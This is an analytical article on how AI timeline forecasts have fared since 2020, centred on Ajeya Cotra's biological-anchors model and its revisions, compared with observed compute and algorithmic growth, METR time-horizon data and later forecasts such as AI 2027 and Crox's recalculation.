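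OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, show separately how inference compute and reinforcement learning compute affected its score on AIME, a mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 16. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent, which multiplied the odds by four. At that rate, developers would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to raise the score from 20 to 80 percent.

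Developers could at first scale up reinforcement learning quickly because they had started with so little. If it takes 1 percent as much compute as the earlier training on text, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds only 9 percent to the total. Once the two are equal, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggested that they were already equal in 2025. The rapid progress of 2024 and 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to later progress from the same methods. But Kwa notes that developers have successively scaled up several kinds of training as well as inference, and that one or two more such methods could keep progress going.

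Using a model that reaches a benchmark threshold through longer reasoning may still cost more than hiring an expert. A developer pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model, so if the model needs 30 times as much reasoning to match an expert, each task costs about 30 times as much. A forecast based on test scores should therefore state how much inference compute the model may use per task.

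The compute anchors have a related problem. Cotra derived her model's size from the compute it would use while running, but a reasoning model can use more compute on an answer without having more parameters. The Direct Approach assumes that a better model has a lower loss on human text. But reinforcement learning rewards correct answers even when the model's reasoning is unlike anything a person would write, so it can improve a model's work while making its text easier to distinguish from a human's.

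Training runs also use only part of a developer's research compute. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that the share at OpenAI is about a tenth. A company can therefore run many more experiments, and find better algorithms, without enlarging its largest training run.

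## How the forecasts have fared since 2020

In 2022, before there was much new data to check her forecast against, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent, and gave 15 percent for arrival by 2030 and 60 percent by 2050.

### Cotra's revisions

The first of her reasons, which she ranked roughly by importance, was that she had lowered the threshold for the AI she was forecasting. In 2020 she had in mind a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research. If people would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made the research ten times faster would cut that to one year. Automating AI research would therefore change the world almost as soon as automating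 all of science, and it would probably take a smaller model.

A commenter doubted that replacing researchers would make research ten times faster. Recent records on MMLU and on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, had come from fairly simple methods and huge amounts of computation, so computation may be what limits research.

Her second reason also followed from the lower bar. She had given weight to long training horizons because she expected that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as quickly as a person. She still saw little evidence that developers could train this ability with little compute, but she no longer thought the first transformative systems would need it. A coding model could speed up AI research while working on tasks similar to those in its training data. She therefore added an anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with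 a horizon of about one subjective second, compared with an average of 32 seconds in her short-horizon anchor.

The remaining reasons were smaller. She expected profitable AI products to attract more investment in research than she had assumed in her trend lines. Deep learning had not stalled, and scores on some tests had risen faster than forecasters predicted. She also decided that she had underestimated by nearly a factor of ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. She attributed the revision mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events.

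Readers noticed that Cotra's new probability of transformative AI rose by almost 4 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040, then by only one point a year until 2050. This implied only a 20 percent chance of it arriving by 2050 if it had not arrived by 2040. Cotra replied that some slowdown made sense because companies could not keep raising their spending at the current rate for decades. A reader answered that the slowdown might not come right around 2040, and that allowing for this uncertainty would smooth the curve.

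By 2026 Cotra expected AI to automate AI research in the early 2030s, according to Wiblin. In January of that year she gave a 10 percent chance that it would happen by December. She would count research as automated if the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. Other forecasters told her that 10 percent seemed high, but in March she wrote that it seemed about right again. She thought automation was much more likely within three to five years than by December, and wrote that for the first time she could find no solid trend that ruled it out in the near term.

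### The growth of effective compute

Astral Codex Ten compared Cotra's assumptions with what happened, using John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. Crox took his measurements from Epoch AI. The table gives yearly growth factors, so 1.4 means a 40 percent rise. The figures in Cotra's column apply from 2025.

| Yearly growth | Cotra | Davidson | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.4 | 1.9 | about 2.5 |
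| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | slightly above 1 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Length of training runs | no growth | no growth | included in the next row |
| Physical compute | 1.9 | about 1.9 | 3.6 to 4.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | about 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 2.4 | about 2.5 | 10.7 to 12 |

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better every year, but this appears to be a slip. In the same article, 3.6 is the observed yearly growth in physical compute, which is multiplied by 3.0 for algorithms to get the total of 10.7. Crox puts Davidson's original rate at about 2.5, and Cotra's assumptions multiply to 2.4. Correcting the figure makes the forecasters' error larger, because effective compute growing by a factor of 10.7 a year closes any given gap 2.6 times as fast as growth of 2.5 a year, but only 1.9 times as fast as growth of 3.6.

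Cotra's forecast of physical compute was very accurate up to 2025. She expected the largest training run that year to use about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26. Some of her errors probably cancelled out, since she expected that run to cost $1 billion, while Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million.

Nearly all of the early miss therefore came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Between 2020 and 2025, algorithms became 243 times more efficient, growing at 3.0 times a year, rather than the 3.7 times implied by her rate of 1.3 times a year. This made effective compute about 65 times higher than she expected and put the field nearly five years ahead of her schedule.

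Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on the other three main parts of her model. Her main source, a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019. That is an improvement of about 1.7 times a year, which she reduced to about 1.3 because she expected a transformative model to be harder to optimise. Alexander thinks the opposite, because researchers had already found the easy savings in image recognition, while much larger ones remained at the frontier.

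A commenter on Alexander's article suspected that the estimate hadn't really determined the date, because if Cotra had used a faster rate, she might have adjusted something else to keep a respectable answer in the 2050s. Alexander replied that only one suitable study existed in 2020, and that even without her reduction the rate would have been much too slow. The commenter responded that Cotra had shortened the forecast in 2022 by changing several other assumptions, so she must have had some freedom in choosing them. Readers can't tell from either argument what she would have done with better data.

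### Whether one wrong number explains the miss

Alexander concludes that correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. He also argues that her strangest anchors didn't matter much, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same date by itself.

That makes the claim easy to test with her medium-horizon anchor, which requires 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The table starts from her 2025 supply of 4 × 10^26 FLOP and changes one growth rate at a time. The last column keeps her assumption that algorithmic progress eventually runs out, and sets the limit at a 1,000-fold improvement. Her own limits ranged from tenfold to 100,000-fold, depending on the anchor, and 1,000 is the middle of that range on a log scale.

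| Change to Cotra's figures | Date with no limit on algorithmic gains | Date with a limit of 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2044 | 2044 |
| Algorithms improve 3 times a year from 2020 | 2032 | 2043 |
| Physical compute grows 3.6 times a year from 2025 | 2036 | 2036 |
| Both | 2030 | 2034 |

Without the limit, Alexander is right. Changing the rate of algorithmic progress brings the date forward by 12 years, and changing the growth of physical compute as well brings it forward by only two more. With the limit, the same correction is worth one year, because algorithms would have used up their thousandfold improvement by 2026. The date of 2032 requires them to improve about 740,000-fold, which is beyond even the highest limit in her report. Anyone who corrects the rate also has to reject her view of how much improvement is possible. (The calculation ignores her ceiling on spending, which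 would delay the dates after 2031 in the two rows with faster compute growth.)

Crox's recalculation gives a similar reason for doubt. Crox made two changes to Davidson's model, though Alexander attributes the resulting 2030 date to Epoch AI's numbers. The new growth rates alone moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Lowering the compute requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, a factor of 5,000, moved it to 2032 by itself. The two changes together gave late 2028. After allowing for slower growth in compute and considering several scenarios, Crox settled on about 2030.

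Crox based the new requirement on what AI systems could already do, rather than on a better estimate of the brain. Crox judged that the systems of late 2024 could automate between 1 and 10 percent of the tasks in AI research, and chose 2.5 percent as the central value. Davidson's model puts about six orders of magnitude of effective compute between automating 1 percent of tasks and automating all of them. Crox estimated that the leading systems had used about 10^27 effective FLOP, and extrapolated from there along Davidson's curve to get the new requirement. The date of 2030 therefore rests partly on observed performance, as a benchmark anchor does, even though it comes from a model based on the brain.

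Crox acknowledged that the starting share was hard to measure. One piece of evidence was a METR test in which late-2024 models did about as well on research engineering problems as people given four hours. Different assumptions about the share, the remaining gap and future growth gave dates from 2026 to about 2035. Crox's central scenario also had AI companies' revenue growing threefold to tenfold in 2025. According to figures Cotra used, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.5 billion in December 2025, five to seven times what it was a year earlier.

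The scenario also had AI automating about 10 percent of AI research tasks by the end of 2025. In a later model, Thomas Kwa assumed 25 to 50 percent in January 2026, though he defined the share differently.

Cotra's model had other weaknesses that better averages wouldn't have fixed. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that it was overconfident because it treated the rates of hardware and algorithmic progress as fixed numbers. Algorithmic rates from 1.3 to 3 would have given medium-horizon dates from 2032 to 2044. Cotra's model instead gave only a 10 percent chance by 2031, according to Astral Codex Ten. The blogger nostalgebraist had complained at the time that the model, though elaborate, depended on one or two trends, chiefly falling hardware prices. He mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside.

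### Whether the requirement was wrong too

A critic who replied to Alexander thought he had been too lenient with Cotra. The critic argued that estimating how much compute AGI needs is the hard part, and that Cotra had no sound way of doing it. A rough calculation with five factors, each wrong by about a factor of two, will typically be wrong by a factor of between four and five, because some of the errors cancel. But if one factor has no connection to reality, averaging cannot make the result reliable. One example was the evolution anchor, in which nematode worms do most of the computing. The critic also rejected the defence that this anchor cancels out against another extreme one, because averaging two baseless estimates does not produce a sound forecast.

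Cotra's lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor, has now been partly tested. Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, roughly ten times the anchor's median requirement. Even if algorithms had improved only a hundredfold, the limit she set for this anchor, the run would have been equivalent to five times the median. Yet the economy isn't growing anywhere near 30 percent a year. This supports her decision to give the anchor a weight of only 5 percent, although companies may need time to use what they have trained.

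The next anchor, the short-horizon one, has a median of 10^31 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra's training run used nearly 10^27 FLOP, equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 after adjusting for six years of algorithmic progress at the observed rate. The median is about 14 times higher, and effective compute would reach it in late 2027 if it grew by a factor of 10.7 a year.

Alexander thinks this anchor has already failed, because AI systems can do tasks that take people hours and still aren't AGI. But the anchor's horizon concerns training, not the length of tasks a trained model can complete, and nobody has yet trained a model with the effective compute the anchor requires. If models that learned mainly from short-horizon feedback can do long tasks, that is evidence for the anchor.

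Alexander's better argument against the longest horizons is that most human projects take less than a year or consist of parts that do, and that employees who stay at an AI company for only a few months can still contribute. Cotra has made a similar point about METR's scale. One person has to keep the details of a one-hour debugging task in mind, but a team can divide a month-long project. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, AI systems that reliably handle 80 hours of work might complete projects of any size, with some of them acting as managers. She doubts this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs the wider picture might itself take two months.

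David Schneider-Joseph, as reported in *Open Thread 422*, identified a different problem with the requirement. Cotra had to estimate how much less efficient the algorithms of 2020 were than the brain. According to Schneider-Joseph, her estimate was about 300 times, give or take a factor of ten, and her reference points included how dialysis machines compare with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of her comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

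This is a serious objection, because she introduced the adjustment to make the requirement reflect the algorithms of its time. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they become more than three billion times more efficient in 20 years, and a constant penalty can't be right at both the start and the end of that period. Her comparison of AlphaStar with a honeybee depended on the state of AI, but it was much less precise. The objection doesn't show whether 10^16 FLOP per subjective second is too high or too low.

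Alexander's critic also argued that much of the progress had come from longer reasoning, or test-time compute, which was outside Cotra's model. GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times its predecessor's. The critic considered the shift to longer reasoning the kind of change that Yudkowsky had warned would upset Cotra's calculation.

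Another participant granted that test-time compute had delivered about two years of progress almost free, but thought its cost per use made it a poor substitute for larger training runs. The early gains from reinforcement learning had also been unusually cheap. The effect was small compared with the many orders of magnitude of compute in Cotra's forecast.

Epoch AI's estimate that algorithms improve about threefold a year comes from a paper published months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so test-time compute can't explain why Cotra's assumed rate of 1.3-fold a year was too low. Test-time compute may explain why task horizons have lengthened faster since 2024, and her model would not have predicted that speedup even with the right rate of algorithmic progress.

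Yudkowsky's record is mixed. He expected transformative AI sooner than Cotra did, either because deep learning would pay off early or because someone would find a new approach. Progress so far has come from deep learning, as Cotra's model also assumed. His one well-known numerical forecast comes from a half-serious bet with the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds on 2030, as Astral Codex Ten notes.

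### Forecasts from tests and task lengths

Forecasts of measured performance have missed in both directions. The 2021 forecast of MMLU scores for June 2022 was about ten points below what Chinchilla had already scored that March. In December 2024 Cotra predicted scores on several tests for the end of 2025, and nearly all were too high. The exception was FrontierMath, where the record jumped from about 2 to 24 percent a week after she made her forecast. She also expected AI companies' annualised revenue to reach about $17 billion, little more than half the actual figure.

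Cotra's January 2026 forecast was again too cautious. The best measured 50 percent time horizon was then about five hours, and she forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Six weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them on every attempt. Cotra raised her guess for December to more than 100 hours. By September, GPT-6 Astra could reportedly finish about a working week's worth of work, which matched the 80th percentile of her January forecast.

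She traced the mistake to her choice of growth rate. She had mostly relied on the trend since 2019, in which horizons doubled about twice a year. In 2025 alone they had doubled every three and a half months, a rate that would have implied a horizon of 54 hours by the end of 2026. As with the algorithms in her 2020 report, she had evidence for a faster rate and settled on a slower one. But a forecast based only on the most recent year would have depended on very few models.

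*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. Its curve rose from an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes in spring 2025 to four hours by the end of that year. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes, about three doublings short. Mythos Preview reached roughly four hours in spring 2026. Growth that the scenario expected in nine months therefore took about a year, so models advanced at around three quarters of the predicted speed. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between and Mythos Preview's figure comes from reading a chart. The forecast would have looked much worse if judged by the November result alone.

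The scenario's forecasters have revised their timelines more than once. Eli Lifland's median for AGI was 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025 and 2033 in July 2025, after the group corrected its model. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *AI 2027* had placed a similar milestone, the "superhuman coder", in March 2027, more than a year before Kokotajlo's new median. AI Futures Project's next update reported slightly shorter forecasts and somewhat more confidence in them.

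### Current forecasts and their definitions

The table compares Cotra's original forecast with later ones. Several forecasts use more than one kind of evidence, so the second column gives the main kind for each.

| Forecast | Main basis | What counts as arrival | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Brain anchor | A developer can afford a model that raises economic growth to about 30 percent a year | 2052 |
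| Cotra, 2022 | Brain anchor, revised by judgement | AI automates enough AI research to speed it up many times over | about 2040 |
| Crox, 2025 | Davidson's model, with a requirement based on current automation | AI can do every task people did in 2020 | about 2030 |
| A researcher at Epoch AI, 2025 | Judgement | AI can do all remote work | about 2045 |
| *METR Time Horizons*, 2026 | Time horizon | AGI | about 2029 |
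| AI Futures Project, 2026 (Kokotajlo) | Time horizon and effective compute | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| METR, 2026 (Kwa) | Automation as a function of effective compute | AI does 99 percent of AI research and development | about 2032 |
| Wilbin, 2026 (interview with Cotra) | Judgement | AI automates AI research | early 2030s |

Kokotajlo and Lifland are the clearest example of a disagreement about trends, because they use the same model and the same definition of an automated coder. Lifland's median had been mid-2032, so a move similar to Kokotajlo's puts it at about the end of 2030, two and a half years after Kokotajlo's. That gap can only come from different views of the evidence and of how quickly progress will continue.

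*METR Time Horizons* shows how much a forecast based on time horizons depends on their growth rate lasting. It calculates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, which it says suggests AGI in about three years. But it predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of developers' compute.

Some forecasters expect a shortage of money to end the trend instead. Alexander, answering a reader who feared a financial crash, guessed that a crash would delay progress by only a year or two, because Google or another rich company would buy the failed firms' data centres and hire their staff. Another reader replied that investment in new chip factories would also stop, leaving the world's yearly supply of compute roughly flat. That would be a much larger setback for a forecast based on rapid growth in effective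 compute.

Differences in definition are harder to measure, because converting a date for one milestone into a date for another requires a theory of what happens between them. In Davidson's model, AI can do the rest of the economy's tasks one or two years after it can do AI research. Adding two years to Kwa's date gives 2034, still more than a decade before the Epoch AI researcher's date for remote work. On that model, most of the gap between the two forecasts comes from disagreement about the speed of progress. Someone who thinks that computation, experiments or human judgement will slow automated research could accept Kwa's date for AI research and still expect the rest of the economy to take much longer.

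Forecasters can also change their definitions after making a forecast. Cotra lowered her threshold in 2022, which brought her date forward even where her view of the trends stayed the same. Many people have instead raised their standard for "AGI". Alexander agreed with a reader who said that today's language models would once have counted, and joked that people had changed the meaning because they expected something more exciting. If forecasts keep placing AGI ten years away, the cause could be slow progress or a rising standard.

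Most of these forecasts also assume that governments will let development continue. Cotra's 2020 report explicitly left out events that might halt AI research. One reader objected in 2022 that chip factories are expensive, easy to find and therefore easy to control. If regulation delayed AI by 20 years, all forecasts based on hardware trends would give the wrong date, even if their growth rates and compute requirements were correct.
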